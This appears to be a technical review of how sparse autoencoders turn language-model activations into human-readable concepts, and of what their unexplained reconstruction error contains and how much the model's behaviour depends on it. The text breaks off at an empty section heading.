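# Turning the outputs of interpretability methods into concepts people can understand

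## What does an interpretability method return?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Many of its methods split the numbers inside a network into simpler parts. These parts are vectors, or lists of numbers, and they don't come with meanings attached. A concept, by contrast, is an idea that a person can state, recognise in new cases and reason with. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) treat extracting the parts and turning them into concepts as separate problems. Most work on the second problem concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots.

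### From input to activations

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Most current models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The model turns each token into a vector, and every layer then computes new vectors from those of the layer before. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes this compactly. If $x_0$ is the input, $L$ the number of layers and $h_i$ the calculation that layer $i$ performs, then

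$$x_i = h_i(x_{i-1}), \qquad 1 \le i \le L,$$

and the last vector, $x_L$, yields the probabilities. The calculations use weights, numbers that training fixes and that stay the same for every input. An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input, so it changes whenever the input does.

Each transformer layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models including Pythia-70M, whose residual stream holds 512 numbers for each token.

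A model can still be a black box to someone who has its weights and can compute all of this. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three kinds of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that comes from the character and scale of machine learning algorithms. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy, and education can cure the illiteracy, but the third kind remains. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers can record all of a network's neurons (its individual units) at once, silence or stimulate them, and try any input, but single neurons still show no consistent relation to what the network does.

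The developers are mostly in the same position. They design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produced. One of the paper's examples is a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round like hours on a clock. A person might use simple carries, but the network used Fourier transforms, a technique for handling waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

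### Neurons, features and superposition

Neurons are the obvious parts to examine first. Some vision models have neurons that respond to curves and little else. More often, especially in language models, a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, so an observer learns rather little about the input from seeing that it is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) give the example of a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an earlier count by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model.

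The leading explanation assumes that networks represent features linearly. A feature, on this view, is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in activation space. The feature's strength is how far the activation extends along that direction. If features with directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ have strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $a_1w_1 + a_2w_2 + \dots$. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

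Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, combined this view with a fact about geometry. In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but the number that can be *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use this to store more features than they have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap. A neuron then responds partly to many features, which makes it polysemantic. The overlap also causes interference, so a reading along one direction includes a little of every overlapping feature that is present.

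Superposition causes few errors if features are rarely present together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number. Each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the network stores the difference $f_1 - f_2$. The difference is $1$ if only the first feature is present and $-1$ if only the second is. The scheme fails when both are present, because the difference is then zero, as it is when both are absent. If each feature independently has a 1% chance of being present, this happens once in ten thousand inputs. Storing only the first feature and always guessing "absent" for the second would be wrong once in a hundred.

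Elhage and colleagues found arrangements of this kind in toy networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs (80% sparsity), it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. The experiment shows that superposition can happen, but the team thought it "very unclear" what to generalise from it to real networks.

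Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions 45 degrees from the neuron axes makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions don't overlap. On the linear view, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that some concepts are directions, which has a good deal of support, from the strong claim that all of them are, which is false for at least some models.

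A feature also may not be a concept that people have. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that humans understand, but hesitated because a model that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that nobody has recognised yet. Even a perfect list of a model's features could therefore include some that people have no concept for.

### The sparse autoencoder

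If networks do use superposition, a method for finding features has to return more directions than an activation has numbers. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, cannot do this. The most popular method that can is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called a dictionary. The formulas below follow *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024).

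The first half, the encoder, takes an activation $x$ and assigns a value to each dictionary entry:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}).$$

The matrix $W_{enc}$ scores the activation once for every entry, the two $b$ terms are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative scores into zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its value and adds up the results:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}.$$

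The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the dictionary's directions. A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its direction and its value. Many papers call a latent a "feature", which assumes what the method is supposed to establish. A latent is an *estimate* of a feature and may be wrong.

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

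The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latent values, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, and is meant to keep most latents at zero. Researchers measure sparsity as $L_0$, the average number of latents active at once. The penalty is an imperfect proxy for $L_0$, and it also pushes the values of the active latents towards zero. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction alone. $L_0$ is then equal to $k$, which the researcher chooses.

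Dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

In practice, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never matches the activation $x$ exactly, which leaves an error vector, $x - \hat{x}$. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) calls this vector SAE error or "dark matter" and finds that it has structure. Other papers call it the residual, a confusing name because the residual stream is something else. In circuit diagrams, which trace how latents affect one another and the output, an error node represents this error.

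An SAE returns only numbers: one dictionary for the layer and, for each activation, a leftover vector and a short list of active latents with their values.

### A worked example

In a small example, an activation has two numbers, $(1.5,\ 1.3)$, and a dictionary has three directions: A = $(1, 0)$, B = $(0, 1)$ and C = $(0.6, 0.8)$. The offsets are zero, and the goal is to find the combination of directions that best rebuilds the activation.

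| Directions used | Values | Leftover vector | Share of squared length left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | (0, 1.3) | 42.9% |
| B | 1.3 | (1.5, 0) | 57.1% |
| C | 1.94 | (0.336, −0.252) | 4.5% |
| A and B | 1.5 and 1.3 | (0, 0) | 0% |
| A and C | 0.525 and 1.625 | (0, 0) | 0% |

With one latent allowed, C gives by far the best fit. Its value is $1.5 \times 0.6 + 1.3 \times 0.8 = 1.94$, and it misses only about a twentieth of the activation's squared length. With two allowed, A and B reconstruct the activation exactly, without C. Suppose that A stands for French text, B for legal text and C for French court rulings. The method then describes the same activation either as "French court ruling" with a small remainder, or as "French" and "legal" with none. The choice of sparsity therefore determines both the concepts the method extracts and the remainder.

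The last row of the table shows that A and C also fit exactly, so a perfect reconstruction is not enough to identify the right latents. The penalty in the loss is also smaller for A and C than for A and B, because their values add up to 2.15 rather than 2.8.

A real encoder is cruder than this search because it scores every latent in a single step, without comparing combinations. If a TopK encoder with $k = 2$ scored latents with the dictionary's own directions, as Gao and colleagues' encoders do at the start of training, it would pick C at 1.94 and A at 1.5. This would count their overlap twice and leave a squared error equal to 36% of the activation's squared length. Training can reduce such errors by changing the encoder's weights, but the encoder still can't compare combinations.

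A better score on reconstruction and sparsity also doesn't always mean a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary, with an entry for every possible vector, could rebuild each activation perfectly from a single latent. It would be useless because it would only list the activations again.

### From a vector to a concept

Several things have to go right before a direction can serve as a concept:

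1. A method finds a direction.
2. Someone, or a language model, describes it in words.
3. The description predicts when the latent will be active on new inputs.
4. Changing the direction changes the model's behaviour in the way the description suggests.
5. A person can use the result.

The literature divides this path in different ways. Sharkey and colleagues divide it into decomposition, description and validation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a two-part test from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben. Under this test, a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. The theoretical paper *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) covers only decomposition and leaves description and validation for separate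 treatment.

Three tools recur in this work. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have named in advance. Ablation means removing a component, or replacing it with zero or an average value, to see what changes. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or fixing a latent's value.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Description is the easiest step, which makes it the weakest evidence. Researchers usually collect the inputs that most activate a latent and look for what they share, and people easily find similarities. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which the top examples for random directions formed coherent patterns about as often as those for trained neurons.

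Predicting a latent's activity from its description is a harder test. Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretation, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on other text. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. The lowest-scoring description, "actions performed by a subject or object", sounds like a concept but did not predict the latent's activity.

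A model can also hardly depend on a latent or neuron that faithfully tracks a property. Gurnee and colleagues, in work reviewed by Shi and colleagues, found neurons that detect French text. Ablating one such neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8% in a model with 70 million weights, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. "Detects French" may fairly describe the neuron in the larger model, but that model mostly handles French without relying on it.

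Sometimes a latent's description matches its effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that is active almost only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the latent helps to complete "let's". Even so, the label "apostrophes" is too broad, because the latent is inactive on some apostrophes and other latents cover the ones in "I'll" and "don't".

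Whether a person can use the result depends on what they want to do with it. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, which is a demanding standard. When Ronge and colleagues repeated some of Anthropic's steering demonstrations on the open model Llama 3.1, the basic effect appeared but was sensitive to the layer, the strength of the intervention and the context. A person can use a latent like that for a vivid demonstration, but probably not for dependable control of the model.

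## What is left over after features are extracted, and why is it hard to interpret?

Public sparse autoencoders fail to capture between a fifth and a third of the variation in activations at one well-studied middle layer of Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. The leftover vector has some regular structure, so it can't all be noise, but researchers have turned little of it into concepts. They have proposed several causes, and a better method could remove some but perhaps not others.

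### How large is it?

The usual measure of what is left over is the fraction of variance unexplained. It is the average squared length of the leftover vector divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the reconstruction is no more accurate than always predicting the mean.

A single dominant direction can make this score misleading. In many language models, a few activations contain enormous values, known as massive activations, that hardly depend on the input. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values concentrate 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score almost regardless of how it handles the rest. For example, if the direction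 carries 99% of the variance, an SAE that reconstructs it perfectly and misses 30% of everything else still explains 99.7% of the total. One of their sets of SAEs, for Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Published dictionaries differ a lot in this respect. For each collection, Delisle and Tan divided the fraction unexplained outside the dominant direction by the fraction unexplained overall. The median ratio was about 99 for Qwen Scope and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The Qwen Scope figure is partly unfair because its developers left out extreme activations during training. Leaving them out of the test too lowers the ratio to about 1.03. Most of the evidence below comes from the original Gemma Scope and Llama Scope,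 so this distortion should hardly affect it.

### Predicting the leftover from the activation

Engels and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of what is left over. They used Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, with the public SAEs for each. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded roughly the first 200 tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct more accurately. This left about 247,000 activations. For each SAE, they fitted two linear regressions on 150,000 of these activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

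One regression predicted the squared length of the leftover vector from the activation, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for) between 0.70 and 0.95. So an activation is enough to predict fairly accurately how badly the SAE will reconstruct it. Cruder predictors, such as the token's identity or the activation's length, did much worse except in the first few layers, where the token's identity did better.

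The other regression predicted the entire leftover vector, direction included, by multiplying the activation by a matrix $B$. Here $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72, and it fell as dictionaries grew wider or used more latents at once. The regression splits the leftover into two parts (leaving out a constant offset):

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear part}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear part}}.$$

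The names can be misleading because the nonlinear part is whatever the matrix fails to predict. Shi and colleagues point out that it need not consist of nonlinear features.

A linear formula can sometimes predict a squared length. Suppose the leftover consists of missed features at right angles to one another, each with strength 2 when present and 0 when absent. Each feature present adds 4 to the squared length, so a linear probe can predict the total exactly by doubling the strength along each missed direction and adding the results. The prediction is less accurate when strengths vary or directions overlap, and random noise has no such regularity. Engels and colleagues therefore took the high $R^2$ as a sign that much of the leftover consists of ordinary features that the dictionary hasn't learned.

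According to the study's abstract, the second regression can linearly predict "about half" of the error vector. The underlying $R^2$ ranges from 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE, and is averaged over coordinates. Shi and colleagues note that such an average is not necessarily the share of total variance explained. For example, if an error vector has two coordinates with variances 9 and 1, and the regression reaches an $R^2$ of 0.2 on the first and 0.8 on the second, the average is 0.5, but the regression explains only $0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$ of the total variance of 10, or 26%.

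Engels and colleagues tested in several ways whether the linear and nonlinear parts really differ. The squared length of the linear part was easier to predict from the activation than that of the nonlinear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer missed features. They also trained a new SAE on each part, using the leftover from an SAE with about 16,000 latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which they chose because its two parts are about equal in size. The new SAE for the linear part left 0.54 of the variance unexplained, and the one for the nonlinear part left 0.59. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents from each new SAE and used them to predict when the latents would be active. It did about 5 percentage points better on latents from the linear part.

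These differences are in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but they are small and come from a single SAE. More strikingly, both new SAEs failed to capture more than half of their input. This was true even for the linear part, which supposedly contains the features that the first dictionary missed.

### Does a larger dictionary help?

An obvious remedy is to add latents. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active at once, Engels and colleagues fitted a curve to the fraction of variance unexplained. Shi and colleagues give it as

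$$U(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317},$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the first stays the same.

| Latents | Shrinking term | Total unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.25 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.033 | 0.22 |
| 16,777,216 (extrapolated) | 0.014 | 0.20 |
| 1,073,741,824 (extrapolated) | 0.004 | 0.19 |

Halving the shrinking term takes about nine times as many latents. Increasing the number of latents from 16,384 to a million removes 9 percentage points, and increasing it to a billion would remove only 3 more. If the fit holds, no dictionary of this kind gets below 0.186.

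Engels and colleagues also found that in this layer the nonlinear part of the leftover stays roughly constant as the dictionary grows, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the linear part shrinking. The nonlinear part would then be about half of the leftover at 16,384 latents and roughly 70% at a million. In some other layers, the nonlinear part was a little smaller in larger dictionaries.

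Gao and colleagues had already seen the same flattening in GPT-4, in a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Their fit improved substantially once they added a constant, and they modelled how the constant depends on $k$, the number of active latents:

$$\text{constant} = \exp(-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k).$$

This gives 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128, so allowing more latents at once slightly lowers the apparent floor. At 60 active latents the formula gives 0.19, almost the same as the Gemma figure. That may be a coincidence, because the models, the SAE designs and how the activations were prepared all differ.

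To see what could cause a constant term in the error, Gao and colleagues also trained SAEs on random vectors from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Random vectors have no features to find, and a larger dictionary barely helped. The error fell with dictionary width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from the small model GPT-2. If activations contain some unstructured noise, it would flatten their error curve in this way.

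The same control shows why an extrapolated constant doesn't prove that a floor exists. A component that shrinks with exponent −0.04 falls by only 15% when the dictionary grows 64-fold, the range of widths in the Gemma fit, so it would look almost flat there even though it has no floor. The public dictionaries also received different amounts of training at different widths, which could also bend the curve. Any constant applies only to one kind of SAE at one level of sparsity; the useless, infinitely large dictionary mentioned earlier would have no leftover.

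Layers also differ in how much they gain from wider SAEs. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. They compared the results with the shape of each layer's activations, measured mainly by intrinsic dimension (the number of independent ways an activation can vary locally) and curvature (how far the set of activations bends away from a flat sheet). In Gemma 2 9B, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast error falls with width, and for 87% when predicting a layer left out of the fit. In a stricter test that left out whole blocks of layers, geometry predicted the missing layers better than depth in the network did, in both models.

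The proposed explanation is that a sum of a few directions covers a flat region, so it fits a curved surface only near the point where the two touch, and the error grows with the square of the distance from that point. To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. Intrinsic dimension mostly determined how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error, while curvature better predicted the error left at the largest width, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The evidence from real models for a floor below which the error won't fall is weaker, because only six layers had enough dictionary widths to fit one, and the team left open whether any error would remain in an infinitely wide dictionary. A larger dictionary could approximate a curve with more and smaller flat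 pieces, which would reduce the error but create a separate problem for the reader by splitting one thing into many fragments.

### Features the dictionary has not learned

The scaling results describe how the leftover behaves without settling what is in it. Engels and colleagues proposed a model with three ingredients:

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i\ \text{missed}} a_i w_i + D(x) + I(x).$$

The sum covers features missing from the dictionary, with directions $w_i$ and strengths $a_i$. $D(x)$ is dense structure, which no short list of directions can capture, and $I(x)$ is error that the SAE introduces when it reconstructs the features it has learned.

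Missed features are the most hopeful case, because each would make a good latent. They should be features that appear rarely, since one that appears once in ten million tokens does little for the reconstruction score and provides few examples to learn from. They should also be linearly predictable and disappear from the leftover as dictionaries grow. The linearly predictable part of the leftover fits this description, since it shrinks with larger dictionaries.

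O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Anthropic's largest dictionary for it, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. A dictionary's gaps also depend on its training text. They cite work in which SAEs trained on general text lacked latents for a chat model's refusals, while SAEs trained on conversations had them.

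*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows when a feature can stay missing from a dictionary even after the best possible training. A feature can remain stably in the leftover if it varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is inactive. But the dictionary partly absorbs a missing feature that appears only alongside a learned one. For example, if "labrador" is never active without "dog", the best dictionary that contains "dog" has to blend some of the labrador direction into the "dog" latent, even when the two directions are at right angles. This removes part of the labrador concept from the leftover but makes the "dog" latent less pure. The paper also tested SAEs trained on web text on other material. On computer code, their leftovers violated the paper's conditions for an optimal dictionary, which suggests that the dictionaries had missed some of the structure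 in code.

If rare features are the problem, an SAE trained on a narrower subject should miss fewer of them. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, and compared them with the general-purpose SAEs in Gemma Scope. The medical SAEs explained 15–20% more of the variance. Their leftovers were smaller and less linearly predictable, with a larger nonlinear share, as one would expect if they had picked up features that the general-purpose SAEs missed.

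The medical SAEs also had different latents, with descriptions such as "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations". The Gemma Scope latents that were active on the same kind of text included ones for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". Descriptions of both kinds of latent predicted activity well, but a doctor would learn very little from the general ones in Gemma Scope.

This is good evidence that missed features make up part of the leftover and that a better-targeted dictionary can recover some of them. O'Neill and colleagues also concluded that a medical SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires, which seems too strong. Their SAEs still had a leftover, and 183,000 of the 195,000 examples came from a single collection of medical entrance exam questions, which is much narrower than medicine. A specialised SAE also gives up coverage of other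 domains, and its user has to know the relevant domain in advance.

### Dense structure

A sparse description suits features that are usually absent. Some information, such as how far a token is from the start of the sentence, matters for nearly every token. A latent for that information would use up one of the few places available for active latents nearly every time.

Activations do contain dense structure, which is present on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were accidents of training. They removed the directions of these latents from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary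 latents, dense latents appeared again. Some dense latents tracked position in a sentence or paragraph. Others raised or lowered the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter, or affected how spread out the model's predictions were.

Many of these latents came in pairs with opposite directions, because a latent's value can't be negative and the SAE therefore needs two to cover a single line. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. These latents represent dense structure that the SAE did capture, so they are only indirect evidence about what it leaves behind.

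A sparsity penalty discourages the SAE from capturing dense structure in general. Suppose the dictionary's directions are at right angles and the penalty weight $\lambda$ in the loss is 0.4. Minimising the loss then reduces every latent's value by $\lambda/2 = 0.2$ and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. A component of length 1 along one direction keeps a value of 0.8, so 4% of its squared length is left over. A component of the same length spread equally across 100 directions has a value of 0.1 on each, so all 100 values become zero and the entire component is left over, even though the dictionary contains every direction needed to rebuild it.

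*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves a theorem about text in which a model reasons step by step. Such text contains a stable cue, like the recurring word "wait", and a high-dimensional component that varies with the phrasing and order of the steps. Even with a dictionary that could reconstruct both, sparse coding can explain much of the signal through the cue, while the rest is spread over many small values that are each penalised. A reader who looks only at the active latents would then see the word "wait" and miss most of the reasoning.

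Some dense structure may also be meaningless noise. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) model a representation as a sparse signal plus an error that comes from learning on limited data. They found that language models and text-embedding models agree more closely on common words than on rare ones, in a pattern that suggests noise is inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would carry ten times as much noise. This evidence is about representations in general, so it bears only indirectly on what SAEs leave over. If it does apply there, part of what is left over on rare words has no interpretation.

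A better method can handle dense structure when researchers know where it lies. Delisle and Tan subtracted the dominant direction from each activation, trained the SAE on the remainder, and then added the direction back. With 64 latents active, this reduced the error outside that direction by 0.8% to 33.9%, depending on the model. The largest reduction was in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it would bring the unexplained fraction from 33% to about 22%. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs in three of the models used about 63 of their 64 active latents on the dominant direction, so subtracting it freed those latents for other uses.

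Engels and colleagues suggest a more general version, in which an SAE has a small dense channel next to its sparse latents. This would probably shrink the leftover, but it might not help a reader, because the dense channel is itself a block of numbers without descriptions.

### Features that extend over several layers

Most SAEs work on one layer, but a model may build a feature up gradually over many. A dictionary for one layer would then capture only part of the feature. Its latents might look like fragments, and the leftover at that layer should be partly predictable from what the model computed earlier.

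As Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that extends over several layers is harder to interpret but doesn't necessarily create a leftover. The activation at each layer is still a vector, and a dictionary for that layer can in principle rebuild it. They mention Anthropic's work with crosscoders, dictionaries that cover several layers at once, in which many latents had sizeable directions in most layers. This is consistent with features that extend over layers but doesn't establish that they exist.

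Engels and colleagues tested how much earlier parts of the model could contribute to the leftover. The residual stream after layer 20 is the sum of the stream before that layer and the outputs of the layer's attention, which moves information between tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers used SAE reconstructions of these three inputs to predict the leftover. Each predicted 6% to 10% of the whole leftover and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part.

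In the same experiment, the SAE's own reconstruction at layer 20 predicted 50% of the nonlinear part. This much higher figure is less informative because the nonlinear part is calculated by subtracting that reconstruction, which guarantees some of the agreement. These results suggest that information from earlier layers can remove a small part of the leftover, and that features that extend over layers are either a minor cause of it or a cause this test was too simple to detect.

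### Error from the autoencoder itself

An SAE can also misrepresent features it has learned, by getting their direction slightly wrong or assigning them the wrong strength. This error would depend on the SAE's nonlinear steps, so a linear regression on the activation should predict it poorly.

The best-known example is shrinkage, in which a sparsity penalty makes latent values too small. Newer designs reduce it, but Engels and colleagues found that Gemma Scope reconstructions were still about 10% shorter than the activations. Shrinkage can't account for most of the linear part of the leftover. If it did, the predicted leftover would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1, but the measured similarity was about 0.5.

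Dead latents, which stop activating during training, are another source of error because they make the dictionary smaller than it appears. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when nothing was done to prevent it. With better starting values and an extra term in the loss, they reduced this to 7% in their dictionary of 16 million. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's dictionary were live, which may help explain its missing boroughs.

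Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part consists mostly of introduced error. To check whether their method could distinguish introduced error from dense structure, they needed data with known features, so they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations. They added random noise to these activations to simulate dense structure, and added noise to the SAE's output to simulate introduced error. The method's estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for dense structure and 0.90 for introduced error. However, the check failed on artificial activations made from random directions, so how far the result applies to real activations depends on how closely an SAE's reconstructions resemble them.

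If a crude encoder were the main cause of the nonlinear part, a better encoder should shrink it. The researchers kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches step by step for a good combination of latents for each activation. With the same number of latents active, this lowered the unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The single-step encoder therefore probably doesn't explain most of the nonlinear part, though wrong directions in the dictionary could still introduce error.

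If the suspicion is right, some of the leftover is a by-product of the SAE and carries no information about what the model represents. A researcher who tried to interpret that part would be studying the SAE instead of the model.

### Why there is nothing to name

A latent can be described from the inputs that activate it because it is usually inactive, so those inputs form a small group. The leftover vector is nonzero on practically every token and points in a different direction each time, so there is no such group to describe it from.

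Splitting what is left over into directions that can be described requires some way to single out the right ones. Sparsity does this for ordinary features, because activations along a feature's own direction are nearly always zero and occasionally large, a pattern that most directions don't show. Gaussian noise that is equally wide in every direction looks the same after any rotation, so infinitely many sets of directions describe it equally well, and there is no reason to name any particular direction. Real leftovers have more structure than this, but the closer they are to such noise, the less there is to describe.

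Being able to predict the leftover doesn't make it interpretable. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so the matrix that predicts the linear part of the leftover has nearly 13 million entries. Although a computer can easily apply this matrix, it doesn't describe the leftover in concepts a reader can understand.

The alternative is to train another dictionary on the leftover. As part of an auditing method, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) rebuilds a model's activations from a dictionary shared by a panel of models, then trains a second SAE on whatever the shared dictionary fails to rebuild. The existing descriptions don't cover the new latents, so each one needs its own explanation and its own check on new text.

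Additional SAEs trained on what the first one misses would also leave some variance unexplained. By the fitted curve, a dictionary of 16,384 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained. If the additional SAEs miss 54% of the linear part of this remainder and 59% of the nonlinear part, as they did in Engels and colleagues' experiment, about 17% of the original variance would remain unexplained after three dictionaries.

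Engels and colleagues found that the tokens a small SAE reconstructs poorly are mostly the same ones that much larger SAEs reconstruct poorly. A large reconstruction error on a token is therefore a sign that the list of active latents omits a lot, even when nobody can describe what is missing.

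## How much of the model's behaviour depends on the leftover part?

The effect of leaving out the leftover vector depends on its direction as well as its length, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A leftover vector that holds a fifth of an activation's variance may therefore account for more or less than a fifth of the model's behaviour.

Suppose an activation is $(10,\ 1)$ and the rest of the model uses only the second number. If a dictionary rebuilds the first number exactly but misses the second, the leftover part is 1/101 of the squared length, or about 1%, but it contains everything that affects the output. If the dictionary misses only the first number, the leftover part is about 99% of the squared length and has no effect on the output.

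Papers report the "unexplained" share in different units. It can mean the share of variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, of paths in a circuit diagram that start from an error node, or of prompts for which researchers feel they have no good explanation.

### Removing the leftover

The simplest way to test how much the leftover part matters is to replace an activation with its SAE reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Wes Gurnee did this with GPT-2 in 2024 and measured the change in its next-token predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For comparison, Gurnee also moved each activation the same distance in a random direction. In the residual stream, the SAE's error changed the predictions roughly two to four and a half times as much as the random error did, which suggested that SAEs systematically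 lose something the model's predictions depend on.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, replied that this comparison was unfair because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which a direction chosen uniformly at random ignores. They generated pairs of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the activation under test along the difference between the two. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text. Neither direction is computed from the activation under test. An earlier baseline moved that activation towards another one, which partly subtracts the original and has a large effect of its own.

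Against the fairer baselines, the SAE's error was generally about as harmful as a random error of the same size. The two were nearly equal in layer 6, but other layers varied considerably. The reply removes most of the evidence that SAE errors are unusually harmful, though perhaps not in every layer. SAE errors still damage the model's predictions, as realistic random errors of the same size do.

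Lee and Heimersheim also examined end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. These SAEs tend to have large reconstruction errors that hardly change the output. In layer 6, moving an activation along their error direction had little effect up to a distance of about 50, and then the effect rose steeply. The average distance between two activations in that layer is about 82, so the leftover part can be large and still have little effect on the output.

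### Circuits that fail without their error nodes

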